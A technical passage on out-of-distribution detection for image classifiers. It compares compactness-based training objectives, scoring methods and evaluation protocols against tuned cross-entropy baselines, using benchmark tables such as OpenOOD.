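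The filter rejects about 1% of familiar images even when it works perfectly, and outliers in the training data can ruin its threshold. For example, the rock dataset includes a photograph of a marble countertop. Lowering the cutoff from 99% to 98% on that dataset reduced FPR95 from 52.5% to 27.9%.

Teacher-guided training, from Yang and colleagues, uses DINOv2 only during training:

1. Compute the DINOv2 feature of each training image and the mean for each class.
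2. Remove the directions spanned by the centered class means. The remainder describes style, texture and other variation within classes.
3. Train the classifier with cross-entropy, and train a small extra head to predict this remainder from the classifier's features. The extra loss is one minus the cosine between the prediction and the remainder.
4. Discard DINOv2 and the extra head.

To predict the remainder, the classifier's features have to keep information that the labels don't require. The table shows FPR95 in percent for ResNet-50, averaged over the eight datasets.

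| Training | Score | Other domains | Held-out classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Softmax | 51.3 | 73.0 |
| Cross-entropy | Nearest neighbor | 35.0 | 70.3 |
| Cross-entropy | Mahalanobis | 25.6 | 70.1 |
| SupCon | Nearest neighbor | 44.4 | 64.7 |
| SupCon | Mahalanobis | 32.0 | 80.8 |
| Teacher-guided | Softmax | 42.2 | 66.7 |
| Teacher-guided | Nearest neighbor | 22.7 | 68.4 |
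| Teacher-guided | Mahalanobis | 13.9 | 59.1 |
| DINOv2 alone, frozen | Mahalanobis | 1.1 | 81.2 |

Teacher-guided training improved every score in both columns. On colon tissue, the effective rank rose from 5.2 to 12.1. Accuracy rose slightly on average but fell by 4.1 points on photographs of yoga poses. The gains on other domains were much smaller when the classifier was itself a DINOv2 network, perhaps because the teacher could add little. With the Mahalanobis score, the result changed only from 22.3% to 21.5%.

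Even the best result on held-out classes is poor. DINOv2 alone recognizes another domain almost perfectly, but it is worse than the ordinary classifier at recognizing an unknown tissue type because it never learned which differences between tissues matter.

SupCon with nearest neighbors did better than cross-entropy on held-out classes and worse on other domains, the reverse of what CIDER and PALM did on CIFAR-100. Pretraining may have contributed to the worse result on other domains, so compactness may not be the only cause. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, where SupCon was also worse on other domains, the cross-entropy network started from ImageNet weights, while the SupCon network started from scratch.

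### Training outliers into the unused directions

A collapsed network leaves most of its feature space empty. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train the network to put novel images there. This requires auxiliary outliers, example images from outside the known classes. For the normalized feature $z$ of an outlier and normalized class weights $w_c$, their separation loss is

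$$L_{\text{sep}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}|z\cdot w_c|.$$

The separation loss is zero only when the outlier is at right angles to every class weight. A second loss, $-z\cdot w_y$, pulls familiar features toward the weight of their own class. Wu and colleagues add these two losses to cross-entropy and outlier exposure, an older method that trains the network to give outliers equal probabilities for all classes. Outlier exposure constrains only the output, so a network can satisfy it by making an outlier's feature very short, whatever its direction, whereas the separation loss acts on the direction.

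They fine-tuned a Wide ResNet with 300,000 random web images as outliers and tested it on five other datasets. The table gives average FPR95 in percent.

| Training losses | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 3.4 | 37.8 |
| With clustering loss | 3.6 | 39.9 |
| With separation loss | 2.7 | 33.3 |
| With both | 2.5 | 29.5 |

On CIFAR-100, the clustering loss made detection about two points worse when used alone and four points better when combined with the separation loss. Tightening the familiar clusters helps when another part of the training keeps novel features away from them. Otherwise, it can leave the novel features where they were or even bring them closer to the clusters.

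The separation loss also needs spare dimensions. With 64 feature dimensions for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell only from 46.4% to 44.3%. The benefit of the loss depends on how well the outliers represent future novel inputs. Random web images include many animals and vehicles, which suits CIFAR, but they may help little in detecting an unknown tissue type.

### Choosing the layer, the strength and the score

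If the features will be used for anything besides classifying the known classes, it is sensible to apply a strong compactness loss to a projection head and leave the encoder less constrained. A frozen simplex is optional, since trainable heads are more common and the evidence for freezing comes from one set of experiments with a weak baseline.

The collapsed layer is not always the best one to score. Harun and colleagues used energy, which depends on a classifier, and did much better with the projector than with the encoder. Sun and colleagues used nearest neighbors, which can exploit variation that a classifier ignores, and did better with the layer before the SupCon head. Comparing both kinds of score on both layers of a trained network takes little compute.

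The spread of held-out familiar images is a better guide than NC1 for deciding how strongly to collapse the classes. Once nearly all of these images lie well within 45 degrees of their class mean, a larger compactness weight mostly adds the risk of suppressing useful directions. To choose the weight by detection performance, one can train on two-thirds of the classes, test with the rest as novel inputs, and then retrain on all the classes.

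When all the training images come from one source, it is worth testing the detector on some obviously foreign images before changing the training. If the softmax score misses them but the Mahalanobis score catches them, the features still contain the necessary information, and changing the score is enough. If both scores miss them, the simplest remedy is a DINOv2 filter if the system can run a second network at test time. Otherwise, teacher-guided training is an alternative.

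## Testing a trained detector and setting its threshold

If the test images help to choose the loss, the layer or the score, the test result will be better than the detector's performance in use. Zhang and colleagues found this fault in many published comparisons and designed their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, to avoid it. The following procedure is based on theirs:

1. Hold out familiar images. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use 1,000 of the 10,000 test images for validation and the other 9,000 for the final test. Ray instead set aside 5,000 training images. The network must not train on the held-out images, and a nearest-neighbor detector must not store their features.
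2. Choose novel validation classes that do not appear in the novel test sets. Using different images of the same classes is not enough. Zhang and colleagues use 20 classes from Tiny ImageNet, with 1,000 images in total.
3. Remove familiar classes from all the novel sets. For CIFAR-10, this meant deleting 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365.
4. Choose every setting on the validation data, including the number of epochs, the layer, the score and $k$. Then fix them all.
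5. Train several networks with these settings and different random seeds.
6. Run the final test once per network. Report the mean and spread of AUROC and FPR95, separately for near-OOD and far-OOD inputs, along with accuracy and the definition of FPR95.

The choice of validation classes still influences the result. The 20 validation classes come from the same collection as one of the near-OOD test sets, so they may favor settings that suit that collection. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) reduces this dependence in two of its three test settings by using each novel dataset in turn for validation and the others for testing. It repeats each evaluation ten times with newly drawn images. If the best settings change with every rotation, the average over rotations predicts future performance better than the best single result.

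### How much results vary between runs

Haas and colleagues trained fifteen ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with feature normalization, changing only the random seed. With house numbers as the novel inputs, FPR95 ranged from 6.9% to 23.5%, with a mean of 14.8%, so someone who trained only one network could have reported either extreme. AUROC varied less, from 96.3% to 98.6%. With CIFAR-100 as the novel dataset, FPR95 ranged only from 52.1% to 57.6%.

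FPR95 is less stable than AUROC because it depends on a single threshold. If many novel inputs score close to that threshold, a small shift in the scores moves many of them across it but barely changes the overall ranking. For the softmax score on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, *RankOOD* (2025) lists an AUROC of 88.0% with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, and an FPR95 of 48.2% with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. If two methods both vary that much and each has three runs, the difference between their average FPR95s has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a four-point lead could easily be due to chance. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation of FPR95 was only 0.3 points, so the spread has to be measured for each dataset.

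Methods also differ in stability. Wu and colleagues found that an earlier method, DAL, gave considerably different results across runs with identical settings, so they ran their comparison five times.

### Setting the threshold on held-out images

A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs can be set by scoring 1,000 held-out familiar images, sorting the scores from least to most familiar, and using the 51st score as the threshold. Exactly 50 images then fall below it, assuming no ties. The threshold has to be set again for every trained network because the scale of the scores can change from run to run.

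The false-alarm rate on new images will differ somewhat from 5%, even if they come from the same source. With $n$ held-out images and a target rate $a$, its standard deviation is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

For $a=0.05$, the standard error of the rejection rate is 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 images and 2.2 with 100. A threshold based on 100 images could therefore easily reject 8% of familiar inputs instead of 5%.

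A change in how the known classes look can cause a larger error. A detector trained on dogs should still accept a blurred photo or a drawing of one. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the familiar side of their ImageNet test. Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10% for most methods, and the smallest drop was from 72.9% to 66.2%. After setting the threshold on ordinary held-out images, it is therefore worth measuring how many blurred, dark or restyled images of known classes the detector rejects.

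### How many alarms are right

The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common novel inputs are. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are novel, $d$ the share of novel inputs that the detector flags, and $a$ the share of familiar inputs that it flags. The share of alarms that are right, called the precision, is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)a}.$$

On CIFAR-100, Ming and colleagues reported an average FPR95 of 46.9% for CIDER and 60.2% for KNN+. FPR95 here is the share of novel inputs the detector accepts, so $d$ is 53.1% for CIDER and 39.8% for KNN+, and $a$ is 5% for both. The table applies these rates to 10,000 inputs.

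| Novel inputs | FPR95 | Novel inputs flagged | Familiar inputs flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 46.9% | 53 | 495 | 10% |
| 100 (1%) | 60.2% | 40 | 495 | 7% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 46.9% | 531 | 450 | 54% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 60.2% | 398 | 450 | 47% |

When 1% of inputs are novel, only about one in ten of CIDER's alarms is correct. Its 13-point advantage over KNN+ means that it catches 13 more novel inputs out of 10,000 total inputs, with the same number of false alarms. Even a detector that caught all 100 novel inputs at this threshold would still raise 495 false alarms, so only 17% of its alarms would be correct.

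For at least half the alarms to be right, false alarms cannot outnumber the novel inputs the detector catches. If it still caught 53 novel inputs, the false-alarm rate could be at most about 0.5%. But with a threshold that strict, the detector would catch fewer novel inputs, so the rate would have to be even lower. FPR95 does not show how a detector performs at such low rates. The *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports the share of novel inputs detected at a chosen false-alarm rate. At 5%, this share is 100% minus the FPR95 that Ming and colleagues use, but a tester can choose 0.5% if the application requires it. A rate that low requires more held-out images, because with 1,000 of them the threshold would depend on only the five lowest scores.

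Under the second definition of FPR95, the same 46.9% would instead mean that the detector catches 95 of the 100 novel inputs but also flags 4,643 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 2% of its alarms would be right. Setting that threshold also requires examples of the novel inputs.

AUROC does not change with the share of novel inputs, so it can make a detector look more useful than it will be when novel inputs are rare, as *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns. That paper recommends the area under the precision-recall curve for such cases. This area changes with the share of novel inputs, so a value from a test set that is half novel is a poor guide to performance in an application where 1% of inputs are novel. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) therefore reports the area separately for each share.

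Choosing a detector also requires deciding which errors matter most. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, compares detectors by AUROC, FPR95 and how long they take to detect an anomaly. For simple anomalies, mostly the same detectors did well on all three measures, but in other cases the choice depended on which measure took priority.

### Checking the geometry

Checks of the cluster geometry help explain a test result. They should use the same layer as the novelty score. They should also use held-out images of familiar classes, because training images cluster more tightly than new ones.

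Start with the angles. For each class, find the angle from its mean direction that contains 95% of the held-out images. Then find the smallest angle between any two class means. These two checks expose a wide class or a close pair that an average would hide. Haas and colleagues also measure how evenly the classes are spaced, using the average over all pairs of

$$\left|\cos(\mu_i,\mu_j)+\frac{1}{C-1}\right|,$$

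which is zero for a simplex. (Their printed formula has the wrong sign on the second term.) Computing NC1 on both training and held-out images shows how much of the collapse carries over to new images.

Effective rank measures how many directions the features vary in. It is the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares along the principal directions. If the variance is equal in $m$ directions and zero elsewhere, the effective rank is exactly $m$, so a fully collapsed ten-class network whose class means form a perfect simplex has an effective rank of 9. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) points out that the measure ignores the overall scale of the features and detects "soft collapse," in which the features vary a little in every direction but mostly in a few.

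*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) uses the singular values of the feature matrix in place of the variances. Effective ranks are comparable only if they come from the same formula, because the results can differ greatly. Suppose 95% of the variance of centered 512-dimensional features is spread evenly over nine directions and 5% over the other 503. The effective rank is about 13 with the variance formula and about 221 with singular values. The second is larger because singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances, which gives the small directions more weight.

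The sample must also be large enough, since the rank cannot exceed the number of images. Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 images for features with up to 2,048 entries. They studied 110 networks trained without labels and found that a high rank was necessary for good accuracy on other tasks but did not guarantee it. They advise comparing ranks only between runs of the same method. Their evidence is about accuracy, so it doesn't show what rank a novelty detector needs.

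Two more numbers make effective rank easier to interpret. Yang and colleagues also report the share of total variance that lies within classes. It was at most 7% for five of their six low-rank datasets but 65% for the sixth, yoga poses, which had an effective rank of about 4.5 for four classes, so low rank doesn't always mean tight clusters. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) adds the average cosine between pairs of features, computed from 2,048 held-out examples. An average near 1 means that the features point in nearly the same direction, which the variance formula can miss because it subtracts the mean. Ten equally common classes in a perfect simplex have an average cosine of about zero.

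### Good clusters but poor near-OOD results

If the clusters are tight on held-out images but near-OOD detection is poor, the first thing to check is the novel validation images that the detector scores as most familiar. Some may belong to known classes, in which case the problem is in the test set.

The next step is to plot the scores of familiar and novel validation images as two histograms. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that if the histograms of feature density do not overlap, no novel feature in the test can coincide with a familiar one. Overlap doesn't prove that any features coincide, because features in different places can have the same density.

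A classifier trained to separate familiar features from novel ones can then show whether the features contain the missing information. A small nonlinear classifier is a better test than the linear one Li and colleagues use. They treat whatever the linear classifier cannot separate as an error that no feature-based detector could avoid, which is too strong for spherical clusters. If the novel features are scattered evenly among the ten clusters, both groups have the same mean, and no flat boundary can separate them. A nearest-neighbor score could still detect the novel inputs because they are far from every cluster. The nonlinear classifier should be trained on some of the novel validation images and scored on others.

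If this classifier succeeds where the detector fails, the score is probably the problem, and another score or layer is worth trying. For the vision transformers that Li and colleagues tested, irrelevant feature directions accounted for nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the linear classifier. If the classifier fails too, the network has probably discarded the difference, as the three-class network did with cats and dogs. An earlier layer may still contain it. Otherwise, the network needs retraining with a weaker compactness loss or more varied classes.

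### Good accuracy but low rank

Accuracy does not require a high rank, because $C-1$ directions are enough to separate $C$ classes. A low rank is a concern mainly when the detector also misses far-OOD inputs, which suggests that training has suppressed the directions in which those inputs differ from the training data.

A pretrained network can also get worse at novelty detection during fine-tuning. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on images from a single source, its effective rank fell over the epochs while FPR95 tended to rise. If this happens in a new project, saving the network at regular intervals and choosing the version that performs best on the novel validation classes may recover some of the loss without extra training.

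### Good feature distances but poor softmax scores

One possible cause is saturation. If the largest logit is 20 above the other nine for a novel image and 40 above them for a familiar one, single-precision arithmetic rounds both top probabilities to exactly 1, and the softmax score cannot rank the images. Haas and colleagues had this problem because their normalized training produced long features, and they didn't normalize those features when scoring. After they scaled the features down, the softmax score's average FPR95 on house numbers was 18.8%, but they had to tune the scaling on test data. The largest logit, which doesn't saturate, gave 18.7% with no tuning.

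Another cause is that logits reflect only part of a feature's position. According to Liu and Qin, energy scores depend on a feature's distance from the origin but largely do not reflect how familiar features cluster. Suppose a fox's feature equals the dog mean plus a large component at right angles to every class weight. Its logits match those of a typical dog, so no score based on logits can reject it, although it lies far from all the dog features.

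We can test for this by subtracting the average class weight vector from each weight vector, projecting the features onto the span of the resulting vectors, and recomputing the distance score. If detection gets much worse, the novel inputs stand out mainly in directions that the softmax score cannot use. In that case, rescaling the logits will not help, and the detector should keep the distance score.

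## Do these objectives beat well-tuned cross-entropy?

Papers that propose a training objective nearly always report that it beats cross-entropy. That result means little if the cross-entropy network used fewer training epochs, simpler augmentation or a weaker novelty score.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison of CIDER and cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 should use networks that have the same architecture, start from the same weights and process the same number of images. Training both for the same number of epochs isn't enough, because CIDER processes each image twice per epoch.

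The networks being compared should also be trained with the same augmentation. On ImageNet's thousand classes, Zhang and colleagues used the same detection score to measure a near-OOD AUROC of 78.2% for an ordinary cross-entropy network and 82.2% for one trained with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a photograph. None of the specialized objectives in their benchmark reached 78.2%.

Equal tuning effort means giving each loss the same number of trials, not the same settings. A learning rate of 0.5 suits SupCon but may work poorly for cross-entropy, so each loss needs its own search on the same validation data.

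To isolate the effect of the loss, we should compute the same scores on both networks. To choose a complete detector, we can pick the score that works best for each network on novel validation images, as long as we pick from the same list for both. Comparing CIDER scored by nearest neighbors with cross-entropy scored by softmax serves neither purpose, because it fixes a different score for each network in advance.

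Finally, comparisons should use the same test images and code. The Gram score, which compares correlations between feature channels with those in the training data, shows how much code can matter. With an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found it was one of the weakest scores, with a near-OOD AUROC of 61.7%. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) used code that follows the original method more closely. Averaged over 56 ResNet-50 networks and a wider range of novel images, Gram ranked second of 21 scores.

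### Retuning the cross-entropy baseline

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, showed that a neglected baseline can be misleading. In their hardest small-image test, a network trains on 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet and must reject the other 180. Earlier papers reported an AUROC of 57.7% for cross-entropy with the softmax score and 78.2% for ARPL+CS, one of the best specialized methods. For each class, ARPL learns a point that represents everything outside that class, and CS adds generated images to represent unknown classes.

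The 57.7% came from networks trained for only 30 epochs. Vaze and colleagues improved the training step by step, and each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. The figures are percentages averaged over five choices of known classes.

| Change | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, softmax score | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| Largest logit as the score | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| 200 epochs, cosine learning-rate schedule | 77.7 | 74.8 |
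| Stronger augmentation | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| 600 epochs, with learning-rate restarts | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Learning-rate warm-up | 82.5 | 78.4 |
| Label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 |

With similar improvements, ARPL+CS reached 82.5%, half a point below cross-entropy, which it had previously led by 20 points. Averaged over six benchmarks, the two methods differed by 0.03 points.

One specialized method, OpenHybrid, kept a lead on CIFAR-10. It fits a density model to the features and had a published AUROC of 95.0%, compared with 93.6% for the improved baseline. But it was trained for 10,000 epochs instead of 600, and Vaze and colleagues could not reproduce its results with their smaller training budget.

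On larger images, with ResNet-50 and novel classes chosen to resemble the known ones, cross-entropy had a higher AUROC than ARPL for bird species (79.3% against 75.5%) and aircraft (82.3% against 77.7%). ARPL was about one point better for cars and for ImageNet. ARPL does not build spherical clusters, so these results don't show whether SupCon or CIDER beats cross-entropy.

The improved recipe included label smoothing, but only one of the six small-image benchmarks ended up using it. Vaze and colleagues chose the smoothing strength by accuracy on held-out familiar images, and the best value was zero for every dataset except Tiny ImageNet, where it was 0.9. In the usual formula, this gives the correct class a target of only 0.145 and each of the other 19 classes a target of 0.045.

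On Tiny ImageNet, smoothing raised AUROC by 4.6 points when the largest logit was used as the score, although smoothing had made that score less effective in Xu and colleagues' experiments. This result is an exception to the advice against smoothing, but it comes from a small network with 20 training classes, so it does not justify smoothing by default.

### How far accuracy predicts detection

Vaze and colleagues argue that better classifiers are generally better at rejecting unknown classes. Across their small-image benchmarks and three training methods, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95. Some of that correlation reflects differences between datasets, since handwritten digits are easy to classify and Tiny ImageNet is hard on both measures. The correlation of 0.93 across training settings on Tiny ImageNet alone is better evidence. On ImageNet, the correlation across many architectures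 was 0.88 for similar novel classes and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both.

They suggest that feature length explains the connection, because a better classifier lengthens the features of easy images more, and novel images tend to look uncertain. They also argue that better classifiers should be better calibrated, although good calibration is little evidence of good detection.

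Krumpl and colleagues tested the connection between accuracy and novelty detection on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. Among networks with accuracy up to the original ResNet-50's 76.2%, the more accurate ones tended to detect novel images better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was practically zero (−0.08). Most of the networks in the lower range had trained on adversarially altered images, so that trend may not apply to networks that are merely undertrained.

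The two papers are compatible if the effect of extra accuracy on novelty detection depends on its source. Larger ResNets gain accuracy from capacity, while many of the training recipes that Krumpl and colleagues studied gain it from regularization, such as blending images and their labels. They found that strong regularization squeezed the largest logits into a narrower range, which increased the overlap between familiar and novel images.

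The effect of a recipe also depends on the score. In the analysis by Krumpl and colleagues, the particular combination of network and score accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did separately. Zhang and colleagues found that on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a blending method called RegMixup raised near-OOD AUROC from 83.3% to 84.1% with the softmax score but lowered it from 82.4% to 79.4% with the ASH score.

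Choosing a cross-entropy recipe by accuracy is therefore a good way to fix an undertrained baseline. Once the network is reasonably accurate, choosing between recipes requires testing them on novel validation images with the intended novelty score.

### Objectives and scores on four training sets

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues is the broadest comparison under common rules. They trained ResNet-18 three times on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and tested one ResNet-50 per method on ImageNet-1K. The tables show AUROC in percent. The "best score" column gives the highest result among twenty post-hoc methods applied to cross-entropy networks. Two of the near-OOD figures for LogitNorm, 78.5 and 82.7, are the ones Ding and colleagues list for this benchmark.

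The specialized objectives also include RotPred and NPOS. RotPred adds the task of predicting how far an image has been rotated. NPOS trains without a classification layer, as CIDER does, and generates artificial outliers in feature space.

| Near-OOD | Cross-entropy, softmax | Cross-entropy, best score | LogitNorm | CIDER | NPOS | RotPred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 90.6 (nearest neighbor) | 92.3 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 92.7 |
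| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 81.1 (largest logit) | 78.5 | 73.1 | 78.4 | 76.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 | 83.7 (rescaled softmax) | 82.7 | 80.6 | 79.4 | 81.6 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0 | 78.2 (ASH) | 74.6 | 69.0 | not tested | 76.5 |

The rescaled softmax score uses a temperature fitted on held-out familiar images. ASH sets most of the small entries of a feature to zero and rescales the rest before computing the energy.

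CIFAR-10 is the only dataset where the specialized objectives do better than cross-entropy on near-OOD inputs. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, cross-entropy with the plain softmax score beats all four, so its advantage does not depend on picking the best of twenty scores. On ImageNet-1K, only RotPred beats the softmax score, by half a point.

The far-OOD results are more favorable to specialized training. The next table includes G-ODIN, which divides the logits by a number the network learns to predict for each image. RMDS, the best-performing score on CIFAR-100, subtracts an overall Mahalanobis distance from the distance to each class.

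| Far-OOD | Cross-entropy, softmax | Cross-entropy, best score | LogitNorm | CIDER | G-ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7 | 93.5 (ViM) | 96.7 | 94.7 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.8 | 82.9 (RMDS) | 81.5 | 80.5 | 85.7 |
| ImageNet-200 | 90.1 | 93.9 (ASH) | 93.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 |
| ImageNet-1K | 85.2 | 95.7 (ASH) | 91.5 | 92.2 | 85.5 |

All three objectives beat softmax on every training set, but the best post-hoc score closes or reverses most of the gaps. The "best score" column slightly overstates cross-entropy's performance because the score is chosen using the test results. On ImageNet-1K, however, ASH is the best post-hoc score for both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs, so a user could choose it without knowing which kind to expect.

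To judge CIDER's loss separately from its score, we can score both CIDER and cross-entropy models with nearest neighbors. On CIFAR-10, CIDER matched cross-entropy for near-OOD inputs and did better for far-OOD inputs (94.7% against 93.0%). Cross-entropy did better for far-OOD inputs on CIFAR-100 (82.4% against 80.5%) and for both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs on ImageNet-200. On ImageNet-1K, CIDER was about two points worse for near-OOD inputs and two points better for far-OOD inputs.

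These results don't show how CIDER performs with its recommended 500 epochs of training. The benchmark's standard schedule is 100 epochs, although Zhang and colleagues used a method's official settings where they could. On ImageNet-1K, methods without an official trained network were fine-tuned for only 30 epochs. The number of feature dimensions is a less likely explanation for CIDER's weak results on ImageNet-200, because its default of 128 dimensions has room for 256 vectors that are all at least 90 degrees apart.

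Low accuracy can be a sign that a specialized method was trained badly. The benchmark's CSI network reached only 61.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.3% for cross-entropy. The CSI network's far-OOD AUROC of 66.3% is therefore poor evidence against the CSI method. Zhang and colleagues do not report accuracy for CIDER or NPOS, so readers can't check those results in the same way.

The choice of test images also affects the comparison. Zhang and colleagues use neither iSUN nor LSUN, which accounted for much of CIDER's original lead on CIFAR-100. They rejected a resized version of LSUN because its images contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial. The benchmark's website, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has a leaderboard for each of the four training sets, where readers can look for newer methods.

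### Four losses with five runs each

In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) compared cross-entropy with three other losses on the same benchmark. Their prototype loss trains the network to classify an image by its distance to one prototype per class. Triplet loss requires an image to be closer, by a margin, to another image of its class than to one from a different class. Average precision loss trains the network to rank images of a class above all others. They trained a ResNet-18 five times for each combination of loss and dataset. The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC in percent.

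| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.2 / 91.0 | 80.9 / 80.5 | 83.5 / 91.2 |
| Prototype | 87.9 / 91.3 | 80.0 / 79.9 | 80.8 / 89.7 |
| Triplet | 88.9 / 92.3 | 77.0 / 80.5 | 74.4 / 84.7 |
| Average precision | 88.8 / 92.3 | 79.3 / 77.7 | 82.5 / 90.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the differences are small and no loss is best on everything. On ImageNet-200, cross-entropy leads in both columns. It beats the prototype loss by 2.8 points on near-OOD, far more than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.2 points for each loss.

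The prototype loss is a weak test of compact clusters, however. For a feature $f$ and a prototype $m_k$, its logits are

$$-\tau\|f-m_k\|^2 = -\tau\|f\|^2 + 2\tau\, m_k\cdot f - \tau\|m_k\|^2,$$

where $\tau$ is a fixed scale. The term $-\tau\|f\|^2$ is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. What remains is an ordinary linear classification layer with weight vectors $2\tau m_k$ and biases $-\tau\|m_k\|^2$. A dog feature can therefore lower the classification loss by moving far out in the right direction, past the dog prototype.

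Only an additional center term pulls features toward their prototypes, and Genç and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on the other two datasets. They chose these weights by classification accuracy, which does not favor the compactness that a detector might need. They also did not normalize the features, so the loss does not form clusters on a sphere.

The scores differed too. Cross-entropy used the entropy of the softmax probabilities. The prototype loss used entropy on CIFAR-10 and the maximum probability on the other datasets, while triplet loss used the distance to the nearest training image. Genç and colleagues say their results compare loss-score pairs. They did not test SupCon or CIDER.

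Even on CIFAR-10, changing the score can matter more than changing the loss. The best of the four losses had a near-OOD AUROC of 88.9%, while Zhang and colleagues reached 90.6% by using nearest neighbors with cross-entropy. Accuracy also did not reliably predict OOD detection performance. On CIFAR-100, triplet loss matched cross-entropy on far-OOD inputs even though its accuracy was 69.0%, eight points below cross-entropy's.

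### Matching the score to the features

The score that works best with cross-entropy may not work best with another objective. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) studied 20 scores on four small-image training sets, using a VGG-13 convolutional network trained from scratch and a fine-tuned vision transformer. Their three training methods were cross-entropy with a separate confidence predictor, a loss that lets the network use the true label as a hint when it is unsure, and a loss that lets it abstain for a penalty.

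With VGG-13, energy and the largest logit were most often among the best scores for near-OOD inputs. Scores based on class means and decision boundaries did better as the novel images became less similar to the training data. With the transformer, most of the best scores measured how poorly the main feature directions reconstruct an image's feature vector.

The degree of neural collapse helped explain which scores did well. CTM, which uses the cosine between a feature and the nearest class mean, tended to do well when classes had collapsed tightly and the classifier's weights pointed toward the class means. This fits the aim of spherical training, which is to form compact clusters, but none of the three training methods was designed to do that.

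Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then used eight measures of collapse to predict a shortlist of good scores. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18. Compared with always using CTM, the shortlist reduced the performance gap to the best possible score by 51% for near-OOD inputs and 84% for far-OOD inputs.

Those figures overstate the benefit. A shortlist contained about four to six scores on average, and the evaluation counted only the best one, chosen with hindsight, while the alternative used the same single score every time. A fixed shortlist of similar size would have been a fairer baseline. The predictor also needs the user to specify whether the novel inputs will be near, intermediate or far, which the user may not know.

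A comparison of objectives should test every network with a confidence score, a nearest-neighbor score and a class-mean score. All three take little compute once the networks are trained. If an objective wins with only one score, the result supports that combination of objective and score, not the objective in general.

### Where specialized objectives win

LogitNorm's result on CIFAR-10 is the strongest evidence for a specialized objective. Zhang and colleagues trained the same architecture with LogitNorm and with cross-entropy, and LogitNorm needs no second view of each image. With the plain softmax score, LogitNorm beat the best post-hoc score applied to a cross-entropy model by 1.7 points on near-OOD inputs and 3.3 points on far-OOD inputs. Its standard deviation across runs was less than 0.1 points. Its accuracy was slightly lower in Ding and colleagues' experiments, but it needs no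 stored training features.

SupCon also has good evidence on CIFAR-10. It beat cross-entropy even when Sehwag and colleagues matched both the computation and the score.

For CIFAR-100, G-ODIN's far-OOD AUROC of 85.7% is 2.8 points above the best post-hoc result in the table, but its accuracy was also 2.8 points lower, at 74.5%. CIDER and PALM report strong far-OOD results on CIFAR-100, but they used much longer training and a different set of novel images.

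The evidence is thinner on larger datasets. On ImageNet-200, NPOS reached a far-OOD AUROC of 94.5%, compared with 93.9% for ASH on a cross-entropy network, but it was four points worse than softmax on near-OOD inputs. On ImageNet-1K, Sun and colleagues found a large lead for SupCon with nearest neighbors, but SupCon had been trained for 700 epochs, and a cross-entropy network can use stronger scores such as ASH.

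### Data, number of classes and budget

The table shows which choices these comparisons support. The training cost is relative to an ordinary cross-entropy run of about 100 epochs.

| Training data | Expected novel inputs | Supported choice | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 classes, small images | Near or far | LogitNorm with softmax | About the same |
| About 10 classes, small images | Near or far | SupCon with a distance score | About ten times as many images for 500 epochs |
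| About 100 classes, small images | Near | Cross-entropy with the largest logit | The same |
| About 100 classes, small images | Far | G-ODIN, if lower accuracy is acceptable | About the same |
| 200 classes, larger images | Near | Cross-entropy with softmax | The same |
| 200 to 1,000 classes, larger images | Far | Cross-entropy with ASH | None with a pretrained network |
| 1,000 classes, larger images | Near | Cross-entropy with ASH, preferably after AugMix training | None with a pretrained network |

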